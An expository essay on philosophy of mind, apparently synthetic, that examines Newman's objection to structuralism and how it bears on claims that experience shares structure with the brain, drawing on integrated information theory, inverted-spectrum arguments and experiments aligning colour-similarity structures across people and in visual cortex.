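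In integrated information theory, as Kleiner explains, a calculation takes a physical description of a system and gives a new structure that appears nowhere else in physics. The mapping from the description to the new structure does not preserve structure, so the theory does not claim that experience has the same structure as the brain's wiring. If experience and the brain are related by a structure-preserving mapping, as Lyre believes, the theory is false. The identity it proposes is not a reduction to physics, because Hendren and colleagues regard experience as primary both in what we know and in what exists.

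Paßler and Doerig reject cause–effect structure as a basis for experience because it can change without affecting what the brain does. For example, preventing an inactive neuron from firing changes what it could have caused but leaves current brain activity the same. A theory that bases experience on this structure implies that experience may change too, although the person would report no difference. This doesn't refute the theory, because reports might miss something, but it weakens the theory's link to evidence, since its supporters also rely on reports to test it.

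Supporters of the theory have so far concentrated on the experiences of space, time and objects, whose parts people can at least partly distinguish by introspection. They have not derived a colour such as red, in which introspection finds no parts. Hendren and colleagues suppose that closely connected groups of colour-sensitive neurons give rise to small causal structures called kernels, one for each colour, but they call the colour kernel "just a placeholder for now". The claim that all quality is structure therefore remains unproven for the kind of quality that critics of structuralism most often mention.

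They propose working backwards from a map of how similar people find different colours. Researchers would identify the relevant neurons, calculate the kernels and look for the feature of the kernels that reproduces the map. Kernels are complicated and can be compared in many ways, so if researchers choose a feature because it fits the similarity judgements, the fit is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if they found the feature using some colours and then used it to predict how similar people would find the others, or to predict the different colour space of someone with red–green colour blindness.

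## Newman's theorem: how little a claim of shared structure says by itself

If researchers may compare experience with any relation at all in the brain, they are certain to find a match as long as there are enough brain states. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Russell's view that all we know about the physical world is its structure. It also applies to the claim that mind and brain share a structure.

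Newman knew Russell's theory well, having attended the lectures behind *The Analysis of Matter* and helped Russell with two of its chapters (Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*). In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) wrote that, on Russell's view, we know about unperceived things only what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He found this view attractive because it explains how we can know something about things whose qualities we never perceive, but he thought we must know more than that. Russell's claim amounts to "there is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R", where we know nothing else about R. Any collection with the right number of members satisfies that description.

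### Four objects and twenty-four orders

The musical notes C, D, E and F form a linear order, meaning they stand in a single line from lowest to highest. We can give the same structure to four unrelated things, such as a spoon, a lake, the planet Mars and a toothache.

1. Pair each thing with a different note: the spoon with C, the lake with D, Mars with E and the toothache with F.
2. List every pair of notes in which the first is lower than the second: (C, D), (C, E), (C, F), (D, E), (D, F) and (E, F).
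3. Replace each note with its partner: (spoon, lake), (spoon, Mars), (spoon, toothache), (lake, Mars), (lake, toothache) and (Mars, toothache).
4. Call this list a relation, "precedes". In mathematics a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so the list is all we need.

One thing precedes another exactly when its note is lower, so the pairing is an isomorphism.

The general proof, which Votsis sets out, works in the same way. Let U be a set with a relation R, let V be any set with as many elements as U, and let r pair the elements of U one-to-one with those of V. Write r⁻¹(x) for the partner in U of an element x of V. Now define a relation R′ on V:

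(x, y) is in R′ if and only if (r⁻¹(x), r⁻¹(y)) is in R.

Any a and b in U therefore stand in R if and only if r(a) and r(b) stand in R′, so r is an isomorphism. If U has several relations, we repeat the step for each. If V has more elements than U, the same construction gives the structure to part of V.

In the example, the spoon can go with any of four notes, the lake with any of the remaining three, and Mars with either of the last two. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings, and each puts the things in a different order. A structure with symmetries gives fewer distinct relations. Newman imagined four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others, so that acquaintance forms a ring. Eight rearrangements leave a ring unchanged (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), so the 24 pairings yield only 24/8 = 3 different relations. Counting directly also gives three, because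 the ring is settled once we choose which of the other three things goes opposite the spoon.

Four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-place relations among them. Twenty-four of these are linear orders of all four things. Since this is true of any four things, if we learn that some relation puts four things in a linear order, we learn only that there are four of them.

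### Russell's concession

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928, agreeing that what he had written was either false or trivial, though he added that he had not really meant it. He said he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". If R can be any relation, the claim is trivial. If we know which relation R is, we know more than structure, so Russell's claim that we know nothing more is false.

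Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks the concession was narrower than it looks. Russell remarked in passing that knowing how many things there are is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini argues that he must have meant "not finite", because he was thinking of well-ordered events, which form a series in which every selection has a first member. Four events can be well-ordered in only one pattern, so their number settles their structure. Infinitely many events can be well-ordered in more than one pattern. For example, the series 0, 1, 2, 3, … is well-ordered, and it remains so if all the even numbers are put before all the odd ones. But in the rearranged series, infinitely many numbers come before 1, and none comes immediately before it.

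Russell corrected the typed letter by hand, and it shows no sign of a missing word, although Landini believes that the sentence can have this meaning as it stands. Even if Landini is right about what Russell meant, the distinction does not answer Newman's objection. We can put any collection of that infinite size in either order, so the claim that some relation puts it in one of those orders is still trivial.

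### Matching experience with the brain

Suppose that "experience and the brain are isomorphic" means only that some relation among experiences matches some relation among brain states. In the earlier example of red, orange and yellow, if brain states a, b and c all had similar firing patterns, similarity of firing would not match the similarity of the colours. But we could pair red with a, orange with b and yellow with c, and define a new relation that holds between a and b and between b and c but not between a and c. The match would then be perfect, but we would learn only that there are three colours and three brain states. We would learn even less from a homomorphism from brain states onto experiences if the neural relation could be anything, because it would require only at least as many brain states as experiences.

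The theorem does not undermine claims that specify the relations involved. Spinoza specified causal dependence, and Fechner specified the strength of stimuli and sensations. A neuroscientist who chooses a measure of difference between firing patterns and then compares it with people's similarity ratings may find that the two do not match.

Researchers do not always specify their relations in this way. According to Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, a mathematical structure usually counts as a structure of experience if its elements are experienced qualities and its relations exist as specified. Kleiner and Ludwig's *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* (2024) shows that the same experiences can then have incompatible structures. A topology, for instance, specifies which groups of elements count as open regions. We could count every group of colours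 as open, or only a few. These choices are incompatible, but both meet the usual conditions, and we can make either without knowing anything about colour.

### Ramsey sentences

Philosophers of science usually discuss Newman's objection in terms of Ramsey sentences, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Grover Maxwell, who coined the term "structural realism", used them to restate Russell's view as a claim about theories and observations instead of events and percepts. To form a Ramsey sentence, we divide a theory's vocabulary into theoretical terms P₁, …, Pₘ and observational terms Q₁, …, Qₙ. We then replace the theoretical terms with variables:

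∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ T(X₁, …, Xₘ, Q₁, …, Qₙ).

In words, there are some properties and relations that stand to one another, and to what we observe, as the theory requires.

Suppose a theory consists of two claims, that every glowing lamp is charged and that no charged lamp is cold, and "charged" is its only theoretical term. Its Ramsey sentence is "there is some property that every glowing lamp has and no cold lamp has". This is true exactly when no glowing lamp is cold. A lamp that was both glowing and cold would have to both have the property and lack it, and if there is no such lamp, the property of being a glowing lamp meets the description. We can therefore check whether the Ramsey sentence is true without any idea of what charge is.

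William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived Newman's objection in 1985 and showed that the problem is general. As Votsis explains, they argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided a condition on the number of things is met. In 2004 Jeffrey Ketland proved a more exact version, on which a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that fits the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things. For example, if a theory posits a different invisible particle for every flash on a screen, there must be at least as many invisible things as flashes.

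Observational terms therefore add a great deal of content, but only about what we observe. For everything else, the Ramsey sentence still specifies only how many things there are. This brings structural realism close to phenomenalism, the view that nothing exists except what people experience.

Newman's theorem is a bigger problem for structuralists about consciousness than for structuralists about physics. A philosopher who thinks that physics reveals only structure can treat words for experiences as observational terms and keep them. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, gives this as the reason why objections based on consciousness need not affect structural realism about the unobserved world. But someone who believes that experience is nothing but structure has to replace "looks red" and "looks similar" with variables too. If nothing outside the structure specifies the relations,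 the resulting description determines only the number of experiences.

### Real, important and natural relations

Newman expected the objection that the list of pairs beginning with the spoon and the lake is not a genuine relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between, and then showed that real relations are almost as easy to find. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that connects a with each of the others and makes no other connections. The relation of having names from different alphabets does this, and although it is trivial, it is not fictitious.

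Russell's defender then has to insist that the relation be an important one. But if all we know about the relations is which things they connect, we cannot compare their importance. Newman concluded that importance would have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

Other philosophers have accepted something close to it. Rudolf Carnap tried to construct all scientific concepts from a few basic relations, which he required to be in some sense natural. David Lewis later distinguished natural properties and relations, which mark real similarities, from arbitrary ones. Being an electron is a natural property, unlike being either an electron or a teaspoon. If we require that a natural relation among brain states have a certain structure, we could discover that none does.

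Chalmers applies this idea to experience. We can represent a colour by three numbers between −1 and 1 that give its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. But if any assignment of numbers to experiences counted as a dimension of experience, we could give headaches the same three-dimensional structure. Chalmers therefore suggests that dimensions may have to correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience. A structuralist could avoid the problem more simply by naming the dimensions redness, blueness and brightness, but these are not structural notions.

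Kleiner objects to the appeal to naturalness because scientists change their minds about what is natural, and because we may need non-structural language to identify natural relations. He also thinks the reply presupposes that nature contains relations in the mathematician's sense, whereas mathematics may be only our way of describing nature. Changes of scientific opinion are not a serious difficulty, since they show only that we can be mistaken about what is natural. The need for non-structural language matters more, because naturalness is not itself a structural notion, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that structure alone is enough. Chalmers accepts this, and concludes from Newman's problem that any such construction "needs something extra-logical in the base".

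Restricting the claim to genuine relations also doesn't tell us which relation we have found. Votsis imagines painting a line between any two people who know each other. The lines connect exactly the pairs who are acquainted, but being joined by a painted line is not the same as knowing someone. Similarly, two different physical relations could connect the same brain states.

According to Elkind and Shipley, James Ladyman and Don Ross reject a step in the proof by denying that a relation is simply a set of pairs. For Ladyman and Ross, listing some pairs does not create a relation. They hold that relations are more basic than the things they relate, and they conclude that Newman's problem does not arise for their view. This position is consistent, but it requires an account of what makes something a relation, and a description of the relation's structure cannot supply one.

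### Relations we know directly

Russell replied that we perceive some of the relations that also hold in the unperceived world. His main example was co-punctuality, which holds among events when they all share a region of space-time. He thought it could hold between two percepts, and also between a percept and an event that nobody perceives. Elkind and Shipley quote Christopher Pincock's formula for this repair. Russell can claim that co-punctuality itself has certain formal properties and holds in the external world, rather than that some relation with those properties holds there, and we cannot make the claim about co-punctuality true by listing pairs.

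Newman agreed that such a claim would be important but doubted that we understand it well enough. We learn what it means for events to be close together from pairs of percepts, and would then have to extend the idea to the inside of an atom. In a letter to Russell in May 1928, he wrote that he directly understood what it meant for unperceived things to happen one after another. He did not think he understood spatial separation in this way, because he traced that idea to the qualities of his percepts. So philosophers who agree that we know some relations directly can still disagree about which ones.

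Peter Ainsworth reviewed the attempts to answer Newman and concluded in 2009 that none had succeeded. His verdict applies to the view that we know only structure. Russell's reply is good because it gives up that view, but as a result physics can no longer depend on structure alone.

Lyre adapts Russell's reply to the brain. He wants to explain how neural activity can represent the outside world if the two share only a structure. He answers that the sense organs preserve some of the actual relations of space and time. If a light flickers and then goes out, the resulting changes in firing occur in the same order, so "earlier than" is the same relation outside and inside the head.

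This is a reasonable account of how the brain relates to its surroundings, but it does not extend easily to how experience relates to the brain. The similarity between orange and red is not a relation of space and time, and people know it because they have seen the colours. A structuralist could treat experienced similarity as a directly known relation and hold that the look of orange is only its place in a network of such similarities. Much of Carnap's early system rests on this idea. Newman's theorem does not refute it, because the structuralist has specified the relation. But this similarity is itself part of experience, so a philosopher who takes it as given has not explained experience in terms of structure alone.

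### Felt relations that change with the structure

Kleiner looks for a condition that does not single out any particular relation. Two people talking about colours can point to examples and say which similarities they mean. We cannot do this with an animal or a machine that does not share our language, so a theory that covers them has to describe the structure of their experience abstractly, which exposes the theory to Newman's objection.

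Kleiner requires that every relation in the proposed mathematical structure have a corresponding felt relation, such as one colour looking similar to another. The felt relation must persist under exactly those changes of experience that preserve the mathematical one. Without this second condition, any felt relation would do, even one that had nothing to do with the mathematical relation. Requiring only that both connect the same number of items would hardly help, since a great many relations connect two things.

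Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate the condition with three coloured chips, one of which never changes colour. Suppose this chip is red and the others are yellow and orange. Yellow looks less like red than orange does, and the viewer is aware of this difference. We can compare this relation with alphabetical order, in which "yellow" comes after "orange". The table shows what happens to both relations when the colours change.

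| Yellow becomes | Orange becomes | Order of similarity to red preserved? | Felt difference still present in the same direction? | Alphabetical order preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | yellow | no | no | no |
| green | pink | yes | yes | no |
| pink | green | no | no | yes |

The order of similarity meets Kleiner's condition because it persists exactly when the felt difference does. The alphabetical order does not covary with the felt difference, or presumably with any other felt relation. It orders the colours linearly, but it is not a structure of colour experience. The condition therefore blocks Newman's construction, because the existence of a relation is no longer enough.

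Kleiner's condition fits quite well with Chalmers's conclusion that we need something beyond logic, although Kleiner takes it as a challenge to that conclusion. The condition names no particular felt relation, but it requires that there be one, and neither feeling nor a change of experience is a logical notion. It therefore makes claims about the structure of experience informative by adding something that is not structural.

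Automorphisms cannot distinguish between structures on the same set of things if each structure's only automorphism is the identity, the rearrangement that moves nothing. All 24 linear orders of the spoon, the lake, Mars and the toothache are like this. Kleiner suggests that mathematicians may find a better criterion, but he also argues that no felt relation could correspond to a single relation of this kind. If no change preserves the mathematical relation, then no change can preserve the felt one. But the felt relation has to be present for every pair that the mathematical relation connects, so it is preserved by a change from one such pair to another. Kleiner concludes from this contradiction that the felt relation cannot exist. He sees no problem if several relations rule out the other automorphisms only when taken together.

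Excluding such relations would be awkward. The relation "looks lighter than" puts yellow, orange and red in a linear order, and people plainly experience that relation. Metaphysical structuralists could not accept the exclusion either, because they need structures without symmetries.

If no two colours are equally similar to red, similarity to red is also a linear order, yet it met the condition in the example of the chips because Kleiner and Ludwig check one pair at a time. A change from yellow and orange to green and pink preserves the order of that pair, although no rearrangement of all the colours, except the one that moves nothing, would preserve the whole order. When we check pair by pair, a change from one related pair to another always preserves the relation, so Kleiner's argument against linear orders fails. But the condition then requires little more than that some felt relation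 holds between exactly the listed pairs. Changing the colours is a useful way to check this, but the felt relation is what answers Newman's objection.

Kleiner suggests the same approach might work outside consciousness if we consider differences between worlds the laws of nature allow, instead of changes in someone's experience, but he leaves this open. A claim that mind and brain share a structure needs a condition like this on the physical side as well, because otherwise the neural relation could still be an arbitrary list.

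### Structure inside an experience

Integrated information theory seems especially vulnerable to Newman's objection, because calculating a system's Φ-structure yields only a mathematical structure. Kleiner points out that if an experience can be identified with that structure whenever some relations among its qualities match it, then any experience with the right number of qualities could be identified with it. Chalmers calls the task of translating Φ-structures into experiences the theory's Rosetta Stone problem.

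Hendren and colleagues suggest that integrated information theory can help with Newman's objection because the structure it describes is intrinsic to each experience. Mindt (2021), in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, draws a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic structure in response to Chalmers's argument that structure and dynamics can explain only more structure and dynamics. Extrinsic structure is what an outside observer could record, such as the positions of a person's atoms and how they change. Intrinsic structure concerns the information a system holds for itself, apart from what it receives or reports. Mindt had previously taken the opposite view in *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory*, arguing that the theory's notion of information is purely structural and dynamical and so does not escape Chalmers's argument.

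Whether or not this distinction works against Chalmers, it does not answer Newman, because calling a structure intrinsic specifies where it is but not which relations it consists of. Newman's proof applies to the parts of an experience as much as to anything else. We can put four regions of a single visual field in 24 orders, just as we can a spoon, a lake, a planet and a toothache.

A better answer is that the theory's supporters specify the relations. The physical relations derive from causes and effects among the parts of the system, so a given network has a definite Φ-structure and a claim about it can be wrong. In experience, people can recognise by introspection that one region of space contains or overlaps another. The theory can therefore avoid Newman's objection for spatial experience, though it does so as Russell did, by relying on relations we already know. It cannot yet do so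 for colour, because the colour kernel is still a placeholder.

### From bare structure to intrinsic qualities

According to Kleiner, the philosophers William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup go much further and take Newman's problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities. In 2006 Seager described the argument from intrinsic natures as "exactly what is required to avoid Newman's problem". A Russellian monist could develop the idea as follows.

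1. A description of bare structure fits any collection with enough members.
2. Physics tells us more about the world than how many things it contains.
3. So there is more to the world than bare structure.
4. The only thing of this further kind that we know is the quality of our own experience.
5. So experience, or something like it, has the structure that physics describes.

Newman proved the first premise, and few people would deny the second. Together they show that a purely mathematical description leaves out which relation we are talking about. Intrinsic qualities do not settle that. Suppose the spoon, the lake, Mars and the toothache each had a distinctive intrinsic quality. We could still put them in any of 24 orders. The qualities would help identify the relation only if it depended on them, as similarity of colour depends on colour, and even then we would have to say that we meant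 similarity.

The missing element need not be mental, either. A physicalist can say it is causation or distance in space-time. Ladyman and Ross can accept that a mathematical description is too weak and still maintain that the world consists of concrete relations, without intrinsic qualities beneath them. Newman's proof does not count against either view.

Seager could reply that we understand causation and distance only through experience. Newman himself warned that if we know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world directly, people may ask why we do not know others, which leaves the theory "open for an attack from the idealist side". But the way we acquire a concept does not determine the nature of what it applies to. Children learn what "round" means by looking at plates and handling balls, but that does not make a planet's roundness visual or tactile. Russellian monists can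 still ask what stands in the causal relations that physics describes. That question remains even when we know exactly which relations we mean, so they need an argument other than Newman's to show that the answer involves consciousness.

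## Do experience and the brain share a structure? The evidence from colour and motion

To avoid Newman's objection, researchers have to measure specific relations in both experience and the brain. Studies of colour usually measure how different two colours look and how much the brain's responses to them differ. A magnetic resonance scanner divides the cortex into small cubes, called voxels, and records how strongly each one responds. The response to each colour is then a list of numbers, one for each voxel, and the distance between the lists for red and orange serves as a neural distance between those colours.

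Representational similarity analysis measures how closely the judged distances between every pair of colours correlate with the neural distances. A high correlation is good evidence of shared structure only if the researchers fixed the neural measure in advance. Even then, the correlation might reflect the structure of light rather than of experience. A digital camera's readings differ more between red and green than between red and orange, so they would also correlate with people's judgements, although nobody thinks that cameras see colours. The most useful cases are therefore those in which what people see doesn't match the light reaching their eyes.

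### Köhler's isomorphism

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed in 1929 that experience and the brain share a structure. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, traces the idea to people influenced by Fechner. One of them, the physicist Ernst Mach, held in 1865 that every mental event has a physical counterpart and that equal mental events have equal counterparts. Köhler added that experienced order in space is "structurally identical with a functional order" in the underlying brain processes. If someone sees a dot between two others, some process in their brain must be functionally between two other processes. Köhler hoped to use this principle to infer from experience what was happening in the brain.

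By 1960 he had linked the principle to monism. If brain processes with one structure gave rise to experiences with another, he argued, the mental world would have properties of its own, "and this would mean dualism". The conclusion does not follow, because a physical process can produce something with a different structure, as the code of a computer game does.

Köhler's relations hold within a single experience, such as a view of three dots, whereas a quality space relates different experiences, many of which never occur together. So evidence that the brain preserves the layout of a scene is not evidence that it preserves the similarities among colours, and vice versa.

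The layout of the visual cortex partly supports Köhler. Neighbouring points in the visual field mostly activate neighbouring points in the early visual cortex. But the centre of gaze takes up a far larger share of this cortex than of the visual field, so the map does not preserve distances. The map is also split between the hemispheres, each of which receives the opposite half of the visual field, while the scene a person sees is continuous. Köhler could reply that he meant a functional order, not a spatial one. He would then have to say which connections among neurons make one process count as between two others, or his claim would be as empty as those Newman criticised.

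In *Finding out about filling-in*, Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) examined cases in which people see something that is missing from the stimulus. In a 1963 experiment, John Krauskopf showed people a green disc surrounded by a red ring. He kept the image of the border between them fixed on the retina despite the eye's small movements. People then saw a single large red disc, although green light was still reaching the middle of the retina.

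Some visual scientists inferred that the brain must fill in the middle, so that neurons representing it signal red. Pessoa and colleagues call the assumption behind this inference analytic isomorphism. It holds that an explanation of what someone sees is adequate only if it identifies a final stage in the brain, the "bridge locus", where neural activity has the same structure as the experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the inference, arguing that the brain can register that the whole area is red without filling it in, just as a sentence can describe a large red disc without being large, red or round.

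Pessoa and colleagues think there is good evidence that neural activity spreads across a region in some cases, particularly in the perception of brightness, so Dennett was wrong to rule it out. But they also reject the idea that an explanation must find such activity, and they doubt that any single stage of processing is the immediate basis of what we see. They are right that experiments should settle the matter, rather than a rule about explanation. Their criticism does not rule out Köhler's principle as a hypothesis, which may be true of brightness and false of something else. Köhler himself came to describe it as a hypothesis that needed testing.

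### The inverted spectrum

Even if experience and the brain share a structure, people may differ in what they experience. In 1690, John Locke raised the possibility that two people's colour experiences are systematically reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a version in which ripe tomatoes give one person the kind of experience that grass gives everyone else, and vice versa. That person would still call tomatoes red, because they learned "red" as the word for the colour of tomatoes. Locke concluded that nobody could detect the difference.

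The psychologist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that whether a colour inversion could go unnoticed depends on the shape of colour space. As he explains in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, an inversion goes unnoticed only if it preserves every relation among colours that people can report, which makes it an automorphism in mathematical terms. Fewer inversions meet this condition as we consider more relations.

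| What people can report | Inversions that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| How similar the colours on a colour circle look | Any rotation of the circle, or any reflection across a diameter |
| Also which colours look pure | Four reflections and three rotations |
| Also how light and how vivid colours look | Red with green; blue with yellow and black with white; or all of these together |
| Also which colour categories seem natural | Possibly none |

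A pure colour is one that does not look like a mixture. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but there is a pure red with no trace of yellow or blue, as well as a pure yellow, a pure green and a pure blue. Suppose someone experienced the rainbow in reverse, so that things we call purple looked to them the way red things look to us. They would say that purple was pure and red was a mixture, so a psychologist could detect the inversion. Differences in lightness would reveal other inversions. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who had those two exchanged would say that blue was lighter, unless black and white were exchanged too.

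That leaves the exchange of red and green as the most plausible candidate. Palmer repeats the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's argument that some people may have it. Normal colour vision compares signals from three types of cone cell in the retina. In one form of red–green colour blindness, the long-wavelength cones contain the medium-wavelength pigment, and in another, the medium-wavelength cones contain the long-wavelength pigment. A person with the genes for both forms would have the two pigments exchanged, and should therefore see red where others see green. This assumes that a cone's connections in the brain do not depend on its pigment. If the developing brain sorts cones by how they respond to light, exchanging the pigments would not change the colours the person sees.

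Colour words might rule out even this inversion. English has basic words for orange, purple and pink, but none for yellow-green, blue-green or light green. If this reflects how colours naturally group together in experience, someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped should find our vocabulary odd. Palmer is not convinced that we could detect the swap, because a lifetime of using the words may have made the categories seem natural to that person.

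Palmer's general conclusion, which he calls the isomorphism constraint, is that behaviour can specify experience "to the level of isomorphism and not beyond". Two people can discover that they agree about which colours are similar, pure or light, but not whether the experiences that stand in these relations are the same. If they need not share a stock of experiences, one person's colour experiences could be of a kind that the other has never had, and their behaviour would not reveal this even if colour space were completely asymmetrical. He also allows that someone could process colour in the normal way with no experience of it at all.

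Functionalists replied that the constraint is no problem for them because there is nothing further to find. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) adds that the nature of a colour experience depends partly on relations outside colour space. If red looks warm and green looks cool, for instance, swapping red and green would also require swapping their links with warmth. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) goes further, arguing that Palmer underestimated how complex a system would have to be to match human colour experience, and that this complexity leaves no room for hidden differences. Complexity does make it harder for a different set of experiences to fit all the same relations, but it does not show that this is impossible.

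### Aligning colours without labels

Representational similarity analysis cannot detect an inversion, because it compares one person's judgements about red with another's. Researchers who use it assume that the same patch of colour gives both people corresponding experiences. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, therefore removed the colour labels. They gave a computer two sets of distances among colours and had it look for the best-fitting pairing. They checked only afterwards whether it had paired red with red.

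Their method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between colours i and j for one group of people, and D′ₖₗ the distance between colours k and l for another group. A table of numbers, Γ, specifies how much of each colour in the first group goes to each colour in the second. If there are n colours, every row and every column of Γ has to add up to 1/n. The computer looks for the Γ that minimises

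Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i goes to k and j goes to l, then the distance between i and j should equal the distance between k and l, and the formula penalises any difference. It never compares i with k directly, so it uses nothing except the distances within each group.

Suppose one group judges red and orange to be 1 unit apart, red and blue 3 units apart, and orange and blue 3.5 units apart. A second group judges three unlabelled colours, x, y and z, with distances of 1 between x and y, 3 between x and z, and 3.5 between y and z. There are six ways to pair the two sets of colours one to one.

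| Partner of red | Partner of orange | Partner of blue | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | 0 |
| y | x | z | 0.11 |
| x | z | y | 1.78 |
| y | z | x | 2.33 |
| z | x | y | 2.33 |
| z | y | x | 2.78 |

In the second row, for example, red and blue are 3 apart but their partners are 3.5 apart, while orange and blue are 3.5 apart and their partners are 3 apart. The squared differences add up to 0.5. The formula counts each pair of colours twice and multiplies each squared difference by 1/3 × 1/3, which gives about 0.11.

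Only the first pairing is exact, so the distances alone identify x as red. If all the distances were equal, all six pairings, which are the automorphisms of three equidistant points, would give 0, and the distances could not identify which colour was which. The table also shows that exchanging red and orange produces only a small mismatch, because they are close together and at similar distances from blue. Small errors in people's ratings could therefore make this wrong pairing fit best.

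With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to check, so the computer starts from a random Γ and improves it step by step. Kawakita and colleagues repeated this 200 times with different settings and kept the result with the lowest value.

### The experiment with 93 colours

The participants did the experiment online, on their own screens. In each trial, two coloured circles appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, so nobody rated them all. Participants with typical colour vision each rated 162 pairs, and those who were colour-blind each rated 81. Everyone then rated the same pairs again, and the researchers excluded people whose two sets of ratings did not agree well.

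The researchers kept 426 of 488 people with typical colour vision, but only 257 of 548 who described themselves as colour-blind. They screened the second group with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers hidden in patterns of coloured dots. They excluded anyone who could read numbers that colour-blind people usually miss, or who missed numbers that colour-blind people can read. Most of the 257 probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

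The researchers then formed groups of 128 people and pooled 75 ratings from each person, giving 9,600 ratings per group, or only about two for each pair of colours. To fill the gaps, they placed the colours as points in a space of up to 20 dimensions so that the distances between them best fitted the ratings. The distances they aligned are therefore partly a product of this model, which assumes that dissimilarities behave like Euclidean distances.

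The researchers tested 20 randomly chosen pairs of groups for each of three comparisons. The matching rate is the percentage of colours for which the computer's top match, or one of its top three or five, was the same colour in the other group. The last column gives the ordinary correlation, calculated using the labels, for one example from each comparison.

| Groups compared | Ranked first | In top three | In top five | Correlation with labels |
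|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | – |

Among people with typical colour vision, the computer could roughly identify each colour from distances alone. It picked the exact shade only about half the time, but the right shade was nearly always among its first five choices. It did just as well with two colour-blind groups. The 20 comparisons behind this second result reused nearly all the same people, because each one divided 256 of the 257 participants into two groups of 128.

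The alignment between typical and colour-blind groups mostly failed, although the correlation was fairly high, at 0.66. Pairs of colours that look very different to one group therefore tend to look very different to the other, but pairing each colour with itself may still not be the best way to match the two structures. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, the researchers obtained matching rates anywhere from chance to nearly perfect. They think the alignment failed because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for everyone else.

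The two groups did slightly different tasks. Typical participants used a scale from 0 to 7, colour-blind participants used one from −4 to +4 without a zero, and the circles appeared in different positions. These differences could explain some of the mismatch but are unlikely to explain most of it, since neither would obviously bring reds and greens together.

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two people's structures cannot be matched exactly, their experiences must differ. This is reasonable if the ratings are accurate, because two people with all the same experiences would also have the same relations among them. But a mismatch does not show that every experience differs. The low matching rates therefore do not establish Lyre's prediction that even blue looks different to someone with red–green colour blindness. The method fits all the distances at once, so a disagreement about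 reds and greens can cause blues to be paired wrongly.

### Whether the alignment rules out inversion

Something in the distances between colours distinguishes red from green. If colour space were exactly symmetrical between the two, pairing reds with greens would fit as well as pairing reds with reds. The computer would then have produced the reversed pairing about half the time, and the average top-five rate could not have reached 94%.

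Colour space itself might be asymmetrical. In that case, a person whose experiences of red and green were exchanged would give unusual ratings, and their reds would align with other people's greens. But the asymmetry might come only from the choice of samples. If colour space is symmetrical but the 93 colours include more reds than greens, the computer could identify the reds by their number, even though a person with red and green exchanged would give the same ratings as everyone else. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the underlying colour space with its mirror image.

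Pooling the ratings also hides differences between individuals, because a few people with unusual colour experiences would hardly affect the distances for a group of 128. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to align individuals, and they plan to collect that many.

Successful alignment does not guarantee matching experiences either. In 2024, the same group reported in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* that colour ratings by GPT-4, a large language model, aligned in structure with those of people with typical colour vision. The model's ratings did not align with those of colour-blind people, for whom the matching rate was 1.08%. Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that the model has human colour experiences.

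The comparison shows that the structure of colour similarity can be recovered from language, so people's ratings might also reflect what they have learned to say about colours. But the colour-blind participants were also native English speakers who had grown up hearing the same things about red and green. Since their ratings differed so much, vision must have shaped the judgements as well.

### Colours in the visual cortex

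The alignment experiment compares people's judgements with one another, not with brain activity. For a comparison with neural activity, Fink and colleagues turn to a 2009 study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. Brouwer and Heeger chose eight colours of equal lightness from a standard colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal differences in appearance. The colours formed a ring around grey, with equal steps between neighbours. People looked at the colours in a scanner, and the researchers plotted the activity patterns from several visual areas in two dimensions.

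In area V4, the patterns formed a closed ring in the same order as the colours. The pattern for red, for example, was more like the one for orange than the one for green. The patterns did not form this ring in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and their arrangement looked random in MT+, an area that specialises in motion. But it was easier to identify which colour a person was looking at from activity in V1 than from activity in V4. So an area can carry a lot of information about colour without arranging colours as people experience them. Brouwer and Heeger repeated the study in 2013 with a different colour space, and V4 again matched best.

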